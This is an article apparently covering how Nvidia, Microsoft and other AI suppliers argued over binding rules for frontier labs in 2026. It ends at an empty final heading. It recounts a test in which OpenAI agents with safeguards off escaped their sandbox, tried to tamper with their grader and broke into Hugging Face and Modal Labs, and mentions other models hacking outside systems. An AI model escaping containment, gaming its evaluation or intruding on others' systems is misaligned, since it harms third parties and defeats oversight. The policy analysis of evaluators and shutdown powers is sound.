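# Positions of AI hardware and platform companies on binding regulation of frontier AI developers

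## The companies, the rules in dispute and the events of 2026

The companies that supply frontier AI developers with chips, computing power and customers disagree about whether the law should bind those developers. On 15 September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a conference in San Francisco, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Four weeks later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked governments for independent evaluators, legally required incident reports, notice to the victims of rogue AI agents and an "emergency brake" (The Straits Times, *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI*).

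A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A rule is binding on a lab if a public authority or a court can enforce it. The labs already publish safety policies, but they can rewrite them when they like, and the dispute is about whether binding rules should back them up.

### The supply chain and its double roles

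Hardware companies such as Nvidia design the processors that labs use to train and run their models. Contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make the processors. Platform companies buy them in very large numbers, install them in data centres and rent time on them to labs. A lab uses the processors for months to train a model, then uses more of them to answer customers' requests. It sells access to the model directly or through the platform company's catalogue.

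The order is less strict than it sounds. In testimony to Congress, Chilson (2025) warned against analysing each layer as a separate market, and quoted an analysis arguing that weak competition in infrastructure drives model developers to invest in it themselves. The example was OpenAI's reported attempt to raise $7 trillion for chips and computing power. Rules for one layer can also affect others. If a law slows a lab's training, the lab may need fewer chips, and the company that rents it computing power may rent out fewer hours.

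Export controls already bind chip companies, but a rule on chip sales can easily miss rented access. Chinese developers who could not buy restricted chips could rent time on them in overseas data centres until the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against the practice on 16 November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

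Hardly any of the large suppliers is only a supplier:

| Company | What it supplies or distributes | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips and complete systems; models, through Hugging Face | Open-weight models |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing; other labs' models, including OpenAI's | Its own MAI models |
| Google | Its own AI chips; cloud computing; other labs' models | Gemini |
| Amazon | Its own AI chips; cloud computing; other labs' models | Nova |
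| Meta | AI features in its social and messaging apps; open-weight models | General-purpose models, some of them open-weight |

An open-weight model has publicly available trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. Hugging Face is the main website for downloading such models, and Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company.

Many of these companies have more than one role, so a company's place in the chain is a poor guide to its interests. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI by 2023, and it now trains models that compete with OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has promised to publish a code of conduct for those models, NDTV reported. A rule on frontier developers would therefore affect one of Microsoft's customers and one of its investments, and Microsoft itself if the legal definition of "frontier" were wide enough.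 Such a rule would affect Nvidia mostly through its customers, but a rule on publishing open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once thousands of people have downloaded them, would affect it directly.

### Six kinds of binding rule

People in this debate use the word "regulation" for duties of very different weight. From the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

1. Disclosure. The lab must publish something, such as its safety policy or its test results. California's SB 53 is an example already in force. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, alongside its own older policy, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that a lab will write one document for the law and another "for real".
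2. Incident reporting. The lab must tell an authority, or the people harmed, when something has gone wrong. Smith's model is data-breach law. A business that loses consumers' data has to tell them, and in NDTV's *Act With Urgency* he asks for the same duty towards people whom an AI agent has harmed.
3. Independent audit. An outside body checks the lab's work and the lab cannot refuse. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is redrafting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, Lau and colleagues write.
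4. Licence. The lab needs permission before it trains or releases a model. Microsoft itself proposed this in May 2023, when Smith called for a new US agency and for licences to operate the most powerful AI tools, as told in The Seattle Times' *Microsoft calls for a new U.S. agency and licensing for AI*.
5. Shutdown order. An authority can stop a system that is already running, or a developer's work on it. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Some members of Congress would also oblige certain companies to keep a "kill switch", so that they remain able to stop their own systems.
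6. Legal pause or ban. The work stops for everyone, for a time or for good. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

The list excludes liability because courts apply it after the harm. All six rules above govern what a lab does beforehand, or at least while events are still unfolding.

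The United States has already imposed measures close to the heavier rules, although Congress had passed no licensing law for AI. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials judged that its capabilities resembled those behind the action against Anthropic. The first episode resembled a shutdown order and the second a licence. Someone who thinks existing law is enough can fairly cite both. The reply is that export law governs who may receive a technology and was not written to decide how a lab should test a model on its own premises, which is where the trouble in July began.

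### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. It had deliberately switched off the safeguards used in its public products. The agents escaped the isolated test environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) lists three accounts of the episode: OpenAI's report of 26 August, a forensic timeline from Hugging Face and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress* reports that the agents also targeted a second company, Modal Labs, before people detected and stopped them.

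The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Its implications for the future are much more contested. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio objects that this prediction comes with no derivation, and that the agents misbehaved on a test range with their safeguards turned off.

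The objection works well against the forecast but much less well against the simpler worry about containment, which means keeping a model under test away from systems outside the test. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards because it was relying on containment, which failed and harmed a company that had no part in the experiment.

According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, the breach involved an unreleased research model. A licence that applied only at release would not have covered it. A rule on internal testing might have, and a duty to report incidents would have applied as soon as OpenAI knew of the breach.

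Several suppliers reacted within days, and none began by asking for rules. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI* reports that Nvidia formed a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and others to develop safety and cybersecurity tools. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta also supported an open letter that presented open-weight models as the path to safety.

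### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than 1,100 of the labs' own employees took a different position on 28 July, when they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of a few paragraphs. Their only request is that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means slowing the rate at which frontier models improve, without stopping the work.

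They argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research and that, if so, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might then want more time, they argue, but each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet.

The signatories asked for none of the six rules, and they did not ask anyone to slow down in July. A person could sign while believing that the time for pacing would never come, which probably helps explain why the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

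But support was uneven across companies. Andrew Trask counted 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab (1.9%), according to figures thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Some employees of the suppliers also signed, though their signatures do not commit their employers. The Indian Express names Microsoft among the signers' employers, and Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* names Nvidia.

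Critics responded immediately, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* collects their responses. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the labs' leaders, "They could just stop." The signatories' text contains an answer to Sinofsky, because it gives competitive pressure as their reason for going to the government. On China, they say only that the effort has to be international.

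### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must start now to slow the pace at which they improve their models. One reason he gives is that AI has become good enough at building the next generation of AI that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer. The other is the Hugging Face breach, which he considers a warning to the whole industry because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and third parties would confirm that they had.

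His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, ongoing "employee-like access". The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares this with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to the step at once, and he calls on governments to require it of the others.
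2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Antitrust law is the obvious obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the problem of verifying that anyone complies.

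Embedded evaluation is voluntary for Anthropic and would be binding for its rivals if governments did as Amodei asks. Later in the essay, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. Il Foglio sees this as a familiar manoeuvre in which a company accepts a burden and then has the state extend it to competitors. Il Foglio may be right about the motive, but that leaves open whether outside evaluators would have caught what happened in July.

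Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman said that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Nadella backed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" but said that a handful of entities must not control the result. Huang made his remark about new laws a few days after the essay, on the same stage where Amodei had just defended it.

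### The White House's refusal

President Donald Trump sided with Huang. He rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He has said repeatedly that AI companies should police themselves and that he does not want them "stifled", according to ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI*. At the end of September, he and the heads of six companies, including Huang and Amodei, signed a voluntary accord on safety auditing.

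For a while, the Trump administration resisted even some voluntary testing. Trump called on developers to stop sharing unreleased systems with the AI Security Institute, the British government body that examines models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic then withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from British officials. ITPro says Trump has since reportedly reversed the ban.

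Amodei next turned to Congress, where Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But his testing rule is strict: according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the government could block a model's commercial release, training or use inside the company if it found the risk unacceptable and followed a defined administrative process.

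## Nvidia's case against new laws

Jensen Huang has answered Amodei by arguing that the labs already have what they need to make their models safe, including the freedom to stop. He made the argument briefly on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, and at greater length in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, published on 23 September.

Put together, the two appearances yield an argument of five steps:

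1. Safety is an engineering problem. People build AI systems, so people can test them, isolate them and restrict what they do.
2. A company is free not to ship. If it doubts its product, it can wait.
3. The law already applies. A company that harms others with an unsafe product faces civil claims and possibly criminal charges, and customers avoid products that do not work.
4. A lab that can control its models therefore has both the means and the motive to do so. A new law would add little except delay.
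5. A lab that cannot control its models must shut down.

Together, the last two steps make the argument stronger than the slogan about new laws. If a lab can contain its experiments, it should, and the courts can deal with any injuries its carelessness causes. If it can't, it should not run them at all, because an audit or a yearly report will not make them safe. The lighter rules that people have proposed therefore seem unnecessary in the first case and inadequate in the second.

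But the argument does not address a lab that wrongly believes it can contain its experiments. OpenAI was such a lab in July, when its agents escaped a test environment it had trusted. Huang's advice does not help a lab that sees no reason to repair anything, let alone to close. An outside evaluator might help, if it spotted the flaw. So the case against new laws depends heavily on how well the labs know the state of their own controls.

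### Safety as an engineering problem

At Dreamforce, Huang called safety "job one" and then added that "safety is an engineering problem", according to TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'*. Xataka's Spanish account of the speech, *Jensen Huang, CEO de Nvidia*, reports his reasoning that AI is a product like any other, made of hardware and software that people have built, and that people can control it without new rules. 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* reports that in the Klein interview he described AI as software with an objective and no will of its own.

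Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, writes that Huang likewise found two engineering problems in the Hugging Face breach, containment and alignment. For containment, testers have to isolate agents properly in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no route to outside systems. For alignment, Huang wants the software's makers to rule out some of the means it might use to reach its goal. For example, an agent instructed to score well on a hacking test may attack the scoring system unless its training or instructions rule that out.

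Most people at the labs would probably agree that this is an engineering problem, but that does not settle how hard it is or whether the law should have a say. Bridges and aircraft are engineering too, and the law sets standards for both. Huang's best reply would be that those standards were based on what engineers had learned from decades of failures. Nobody yet knows how to contain a swarm of agents reliably, so legislators would be guessing. That is a good reason to keep specific technical methods out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to reject a duty to report incidents, since engineers need such reports to learn from failures.

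His account of alignment also makes it sound easier than it is. Someone has to think of a route before putting it off limits, and a capable agent is useful partly because it finds routes nobody thought of.

Huang also called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice". TechRadar quotes him as saying that labs should "run as fast as you can" and pause if the company feels out of control or the product will not be safe. He went further with Klein and argued that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, because evaluation and alignment are themselves part of technical progress. His argument often holds for faults that customers can see, since a model that deletes its users' files will lose users. A containment failure during a test is different, because customers may never notice it and the damage falls on somebody else.

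### What "shut the labs down" means

"Don't ship the product" if it is not ready, Huang told Klein. Following that advice would not have prevented the July breach, because OpenAI had not shipped the model.

Nvidia's CEO took a harsher position on experiments inside labs. He said "we have to shut the labs down" if they say "There is no way to contain our experiments" and that a model under test will escape and damage the world. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* quotes the passage at length.

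The remark is conditional, and Huang doesn't think the condition holds, since he regards containment as something testers can fix. He was not calling for OpenAI to close or for a temporary pause. The remark is mainly a challenge to lab leaders who warn about losing control, telling them to act on that belief by closing or stop giving the warning. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't address one reason that Amodei, who gives this warning, still rejects a pause, which is that authoritarian states would carry on without him.

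Huang speaks of "we" shutting down the lab, but in the passage he names no agency, court or official who would order the closure, and no law that would let them. His reasons suggest he means the companies themselves, because he begins with the harm to humanity but moves quickly to shareholders and to liability, which he calls "incredible". On that reading, a board of directors would close the lab because staying open could ruin the company. If he meant that the public should close it, somebody would need the power to do so against the company's wishes. Huang did not ask for a shutdown order, which is among the strictest rules anyone in this debate has proposed.

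Even as advice to company boards, Huang's condition for closing a lab lacks a threshold, because it doesn't specify how many escapes would show that the lab has "no way" to contain its work. The escape from OpenAI's test environment evidently did not meet the condition. According to Tom's Hardware, by late September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models hacked an outside system, and Google had confirmed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies. Each escape looks fixable on its own, so a lab could keep repairing its sandbox for years without meeting Huang's condition.

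Nvidia might step in before then. 董 reports that Huang said the company would not provide computing power to systems that humans had no part in evaluating.

### Klein's doubt about self-policing

Klein did not accept that the public should trust the labs to police themselves. He pointed to the description of competitive pressure in the employees' letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. If the signatories are right, a lab is free not to release a model, but would probably lose ground to competitors if it held back.

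Huang rejected the premise, saying, "These are companies with agency." He said he could decline to launch one of his own products if he believed it was unsafe, and that he could not "buy into the idea" that some 400 million Americans were pushing the labs to release untested products. A few days before the interview appeared, he had said more bluntly that labs "never should ship products before they're ready".

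Huang is right that managers are responsible for what their company releases, because they decide to release it. "Our rivals would have done it" is a poor defence for someone who has caused harm. But the signatories blamed competition between companies and between countries, not pressure from the public, and Huang's reply addresses neither kind of competition. He would need to show that a lab that waits will not lose its customers to one that doesn't, or that managers will accept the loss. Fear of liability could persuade them to accept it, if courts would impose liability.

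Companies in the rest of the software industry already have commercial incentives to be careful, but these have not always been enough. Xataka cites the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a software fault at a company that intended no harm grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike had more reason than most companies to test its work because it sells security.

Huang has also conceded the limits of self-policing in his own business. At a December hearing about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government needed to work together. The comparison with AI labs is imperfect because smugglers are outsiders who work against Nvidia, whereas a lab designs and runs its own tests. But an AI agent that searches for a way out of its sandbox is more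 like a smuggler than a faulty chip.

The rest of his reply to Klein concerned the legal favours he thinks the labs want. He said it was new to him for the head of a company to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules before setting its own pace. He had already told the broadcaster CNBC, after Dreamforce, that antitrust exemptions for safety coordination were completely unnecessary and that there were plenty of laws, according to the Russian report *«Нам не нужны новые законы»* (2026). His complaint combines the two exemptions, but the three steps of Amodei's plan raise a problem with antitrust law and include no request for relief from product liability.

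Huang's suspicion on antitrust is reasonable, because an agreement among the biggest labs to slow down is also an agreement to compete less. But if competition does keep the labs from waiting, they could agree to wait together, or a law could make them all wait, and Huang opposes the legal change that each option would need. A lab could then only wait on its own and hope the others follow. Even Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce and Huang's host at Dreamforce, wanted a little more than that. He later said that the labs can set their own pace but must be held accountable, Stanciuc reports.

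### Auditors and the 80% claim

Huang told Klein that he backs third-party safety auditors, which the labs' critics also want. Since he wants no new law, he presumably means auditors whom a lab invites and could dismiss.

This falls short of the compulsory evaluators that Amodei proposes, but Huang still concedes that a lab is not always the best judge of its own work. That concession raises a problem for his position, because the companies with the weakest controls have the most to gain from an audit and may want one least.

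He also wants the labs to change how they divide their effort. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification (checking that a design does what it should) and 20% into the design itself. He thinks most labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs' balance to reverse, and said the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

These are Huang's own estimates, and "effort" could mean staff, money or computing time. But it is worth working out what they would imply if a lab applied them to its computing budget. Suppose that it now spends 100 units:

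| | Capability | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, by Huang's estimate | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Balance flipped, same total | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Balance flipped, evaluation up tenfold | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Balance flipped, same capability work | 80 | 320 | 400 |

With a fixed budget, the lab would have to cut its capability work by three quarters. That would be a drastic form of pacing, though Huang opposes the campaign for it. To maintain its capability work, the lab would have to buy four times as much computing power, much of it probably from Nvidia. The tenfold figure falls in between, with capability work down by more than a third and the total bill two and a half times as high. Huang may still be right about what safe development needs, but the 80% target seems harder to combine with "run as fast as you can" than he makes out, unless the labs have a great deal of money to spare.

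The balance also may not reverse by itself. Chip designers verify so much because nobody can rewire a chip after it is made, and they pay for a large part of any mistake. A lab can patch a model after release, which makes it tempting to let users find the faults.

### Open models

Nvidia's argument about open-weight models is partly separate from its argument about the labs. The company trains its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, and distributes other developers' models through Hugging Face. In July Huang backed an open letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*.

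He gave his reasons in a written statement to several House committees on 1 December, which CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* prints in full. He argued that open models help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety and security. They also let start-ups build businesses and older companies reinvent themselves, he wrote, and spread the freedom to build with AI beyond "a handful of companies". He wanted people in the United States to have a choice of open and closed models, provided that these complied with the law and came "with rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards".

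The safety argument has substance because researchers who hold a model's parameters can study its inner workings and test it for as long as they like, without asking the developer. This gives them better access to the finished model, though not to its training process, than many auditors of closed models get.

It fits badly with the rest of Huang's advice, however, because he tells companies to pause when something goes wrong. The developer of a closed model can do that by withdrawing the model or limiting what it will answer, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because other people already have copies. They can also remove the safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* points out that anyone willing to rent the computing power can download a version of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro without its guardrails from Hugging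 Face. It adds that security researchers find such versions useful for investigating vulnerabilities.

So the safety of open models depends almost entirely on the decision to publish. A developer that gets this decision wrong cannot pause the model afterward, and it may be hard to hold liable when one stranger has removed the safeguards and another has done the damage. In his statement, Huang asks for "rigorous evaluation" of both open and closed models, though one would expect him to want a stricter test before release for open ones. He does not specify there who should carry out the evaluation or what should happen to a model that fails.

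Nvidia has a large financial stake in how frontier AI is regulated. It has committed more than $100 billion to its own data centres and cloud capacity over the next five years, and expects to use a growing share to train open models, Mint reports. Other companies build on these models. Salesforce made its customer-service model Koa by further training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is An Engineering Challenge* (2026). Xataka argues that rules that delay releases or make them more expensive would hurt Nvidia's open-model strategy more than they would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, whose businesses already rely on controlled, gradual deployment.

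### From "premature" to "unnecessary"

Huang sometimes put his case less flatly than he did at Dreamforce. In March 2026, when asked how Anthropic could have better handled its messy contract negotiations with the Pentagon, he answered, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). In April he spoke at Stanford alongside the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna. Stanford University (2026) reports him as saying that government, as it regulates, must also consider how to nurture AI. "We just have to be mindful about premature regulation," he said, fearing that Americans might regulate the technology "out of society".

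Someone who calls regulation premature accepts that it may be appropriate later. In June, Huang told the Associated Press that society needed "new social norms" to adapt to AI and that people would live better if they embraced the technology more fully (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, 2026).

In a July interview with Axios (2026), Nvidia's chief executive called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and argued that scaring people away from using AI was the greater danger. He asked policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that had not materialised, which he called "science fiction". Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that he also said some companies, which he did not name, were hoping for regulations "to their advantage".

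Axios published the interview on 23 July, the same month as the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a third party's computers. The breach made "wait until something happens" harder to defend, though Huang could still fairly dismiss the forecast that AI would end humanity.

Huang took a different position in September. On the 14th, he took a phone call from Trump on stage in Los Angeles and put it on speaker for about five minutes, according to 财联社's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026). Trump called the talk of AI risk a hoax, and Huang praised his grasp of the question. At Dreamforce the next day, Huang said, "We don't need new regulations." He sounded milder in the Klein interview on the 23rd, where he said, "I'm not against laws and regulations." He objected to "the distraction" and said the country should apply the many rules it already had.

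When Klein raised the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, of a 10% chance that AI destroys society, Huang called it irresponsible and ungrounded in research. He recalled that Hinton had once advised against training any more radiologists. That failed prediction is a reason to discount Hinton's confidence, but it is little evidence about whether agents will stay in their sandboxes. 董 reports that Huang made a forecast of his own in the same interview, saying that the world might need a billion times as much computing as before.

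Nvidia appeared to change its position in the autumn. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life, and Nvidia brought him back less than two weeks later under pressure from Trump, according to dpa-AFX's *Vor Anhörungen* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it supported efforts in Congress to write the new restrictions on renting chips remotely into law. The next day Huang wrote to the House committees that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's duty was to comply.

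Nvidia's position was no longer literally "no new laws." But Huang's remarks at Dreamforce were about how labs make their models safe, and the new law would govern who may use American chips. He can consistently want a law on chip use without wanting one on model safety. The phrase about "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" does not mark a change of position either. Tom's Hardware takes it to imply guidance from legislation that does not yet exist, but half a sentence is weak support for that reading. Huang's statement to the Senate two days later defends open models without the phrase, although that statement is shorter throughout and the omission may not be significant.

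Huang gave Congress much the same advice on the safety of frontier labs all year, which was to leave them alone, but his reason changed. In April and July he argued that it was too early to regulate, and in September that existing law was enough. New evidence can defeat the first argument, and the summer's incidents at least weakened it. The second is less exposed to such incidents, because Huang can answer each new one by telling prosecutors and courts to apply the law. But it commits him to the claim that existing law really would hold a lab responsible for what its agents do, which his earlier argument did not require.

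## Microsoft's case for mandatory safety rules

Huang's argument suits a lab that is careful and knows the state of its own controls, but Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, worries about the other labs. He told the BBC in an interview published on 12 October 2026 that in any "self-regulatory regime", "the good companies will do what you want". He also said, "It's the companies that are not as responsible that you need to worry about." He was discussing the voluntary accord that Huang, Amodei and four other executives had signed at the White House two weeks earlier. Microsoft had not signed it. Smith said the company would be happy to, but that the accord was no longer sufficient, according to *AI is less regulated than milk, says Microsoft president*, the BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline.

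OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish safety policies and signed the accord, and all three have acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems in the summer. Smith is right that a promise restrains only those who mean to keep it, but that doesn't quite explain these failures. The case for binding these companies has to be that careful companies also make mistakes, and that an outsider might catch some of them.

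Someone who finds Amodei's forecasts far-fetched could still agree with Smith, because Smith does not rely on predictions of human extinction. SMARTmania's *I mléko je regulovanější než AI, stěžuje si prezident Microsoftu* reports in Czech that he does not consider AI an existential threat today and thinks it best to deal with the problem before it gets worse. He also told ITV News that Trump was right to refuse to slow innovation.

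### The three proposals

Smith described his proposals in the BBC interview and in the ITV one a few days earlier. Together they come to this:

| | Outside evaluation | Notice to victims | Emergency brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers of the most powerful models | Companies whose AI agents escape control | Companies that operate models, and the cloud providers that host them |
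| What triggers it | The planned release of a model | An agent's break-in to somebody else's system | An AI system that gets out of control |
| Who enforces it | Government evaluators, if they can withhold approval | Unspecified | Governments, which could switch systems off |
| What Smith left open | Which models, which tests, and what happens after a failure | The deadline, the penalty, and who receives the incident report | How much evidence a shutdown needs, and who can appeal |

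Smith called evaluation the most important of the three, yet he worded it the least firmly. SMARTmania presents it as a question of whether state evaluators should approve the most powerful models before launch. In the BBC's article, he likewise wants to decide *when* outside evaluators should sign off. Other reports, including The News International's *Microsoft president reveals a surprising gap in AI regulation*, turned this into a flat demand. The wording matters because requiring approval would let evaluators block a release, as a licensing body can, rather than only publish findings, as an auditor does.

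A check before release would have missed the July breach. Smith said in September that Microsoft and OpenAI already staff a safety board that helps determine when models are safe to release, according to Mint's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026). That board is hardly independent, because Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI.

The duty to notify victims is the easiest to write into law because it applies whenever an agent enters a system without authorization, so nobody has to agree on what a safe model is. However, if an agent escapes its test environment and is caught before it breaks into anything, there is no victim to notify, and Smith has not said whether the company would have to report the escape to anyone. The duty also depends on the company knowing what its agents did, because a victim can usually tell that there was an intruder but may not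 know whose it was.

The Trump administration has already demanded something similar without a statute. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports that on 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and threatened unspecified consequences. The kind of law Smith wants would have to define an incident, set a deadline for disclosure and specify the consequences.

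Smith's main idea for the emergency brake is that several parties should hold one. In the September interview he saw no reason to keep the brake "in only one place" and said that the government might "at times" need one too. He told ITV that governments should be able to turn off AI systems, just as they can ground aircraft. Extra brakes help if the company running a system hesitates or has lost control of it. They also make a mistaken shutdown more likely, which could be serious if a hospital or a power company depends on the system. A cloud provider with a brake could also stop its competitors' models. Microsoft hosts other labs' models and trains its own, so those labs would care a great deal about the conditions for using the brake.

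It is also unclear which AI systems the brake would cover. SMARTmania describes it as applying only to AI that controls autonomous machines or critical infrastructure, while the BBC's article refers to AI that gets out of control "in some way". A lab that tests its agents' hacking skills would probably fall outside SMARTmania's narrower description.

Smith also told ITV that a developer should be legally responsible for catastrophic harm from the misuse of its AI if the developer was negligent. Huang would presumably agree, but Smith, unlike Huang, wants developers to have duties before harm occurs as well.

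### Milk, washing machines and aircraft

"Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," Smith told the BBC, adding that every carton of milk in the grocery store faces safety rules and inspection. He made the milk comparison before the incidents he now cites. Brown (2024) reports in *AI will revolutionise our lives like nothing since the printing press* that Smith asked in February 2024 whether the most powerful technology in the world shouldn't have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk.

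Taken literally, the claim's accuracy depends on the country. Hindustan Times' *AI is less regulated than milk* points out that laws in various countries already cover AI, and the European Union has a dedicated AI Act. The claim is fairer as a description of the United States, where no federal statute requires outside review of a frontier model before its public release.

Smith told Fortune that people buy milk without worrying because they know there is a "safety floor", The News International reports. To build such a floor, an authority identifies hazards, such as bacteria in milk or electric shocks from a washing machine, and sets a limit for each. Someone then tests a sample or prototype against the limits, and a product that fails stays off the market. Shoppers could do none of this at home, and because of the inspectors they don't have to trust the dairy.

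Much of this carries over to AI. A business that buys access to a model has no good way to check it. Hugging Face, which was not even a customer in the affair, had no chance to do so. A mandatory minimum standard would also remove any advantage a lab gains by skipping tests that its competitors pay for.

There is no agreed test of whether a general-purpose model is safe. A bacteria count means the same thing in every dairy, but a model's test results may not apply to every use. One customer may have it draft letters while another has it look for security holes, and its behaviour changes with the instructions, tools and safeguards around it. An evaluator can show that a model did something dangerous during a test, but it is much harder to show that it will do nothing dangerous afterwards, because engineers don't fully understand how these systems produce their behaviour. Mint's *Most trustworthy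 AI system demands least inherent model trust* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wrote in October that engineers could trace what traditional software did to a specific piece of code, but "that same kind of mechanistic understanding eludes us" with today's systems.

The milk comparison also has a timing problem, because spoiled milk harms people after the dairy sells it, while OpenAI's model did its damage before anyone could buy it. Food inspectors visit dairies as well as testing cartons, so the comparison could still work if AI inspectors were placed inside labs. That would be closer to Amodei's embedded evaluators than to a sign-off at release.

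Smith also cites airliners, which support his case better than milk does. An authority certifies an aircraft design without proving that no such aircraft will ever crash, and it can ground every plane of that type if one does. His proposal therefore doesn't require a perfect test. Evaluators could begin with narrower questions that can be answered, such as whether an agent that tries to leave a lab's sandbox succeeds, or whether the emergency brake stops the system. It would be useful to know that a model had cleared a list of known hazards, though the public might assume that its certificate guarantees as much as the one on milk.

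### Washington's unwritten rules

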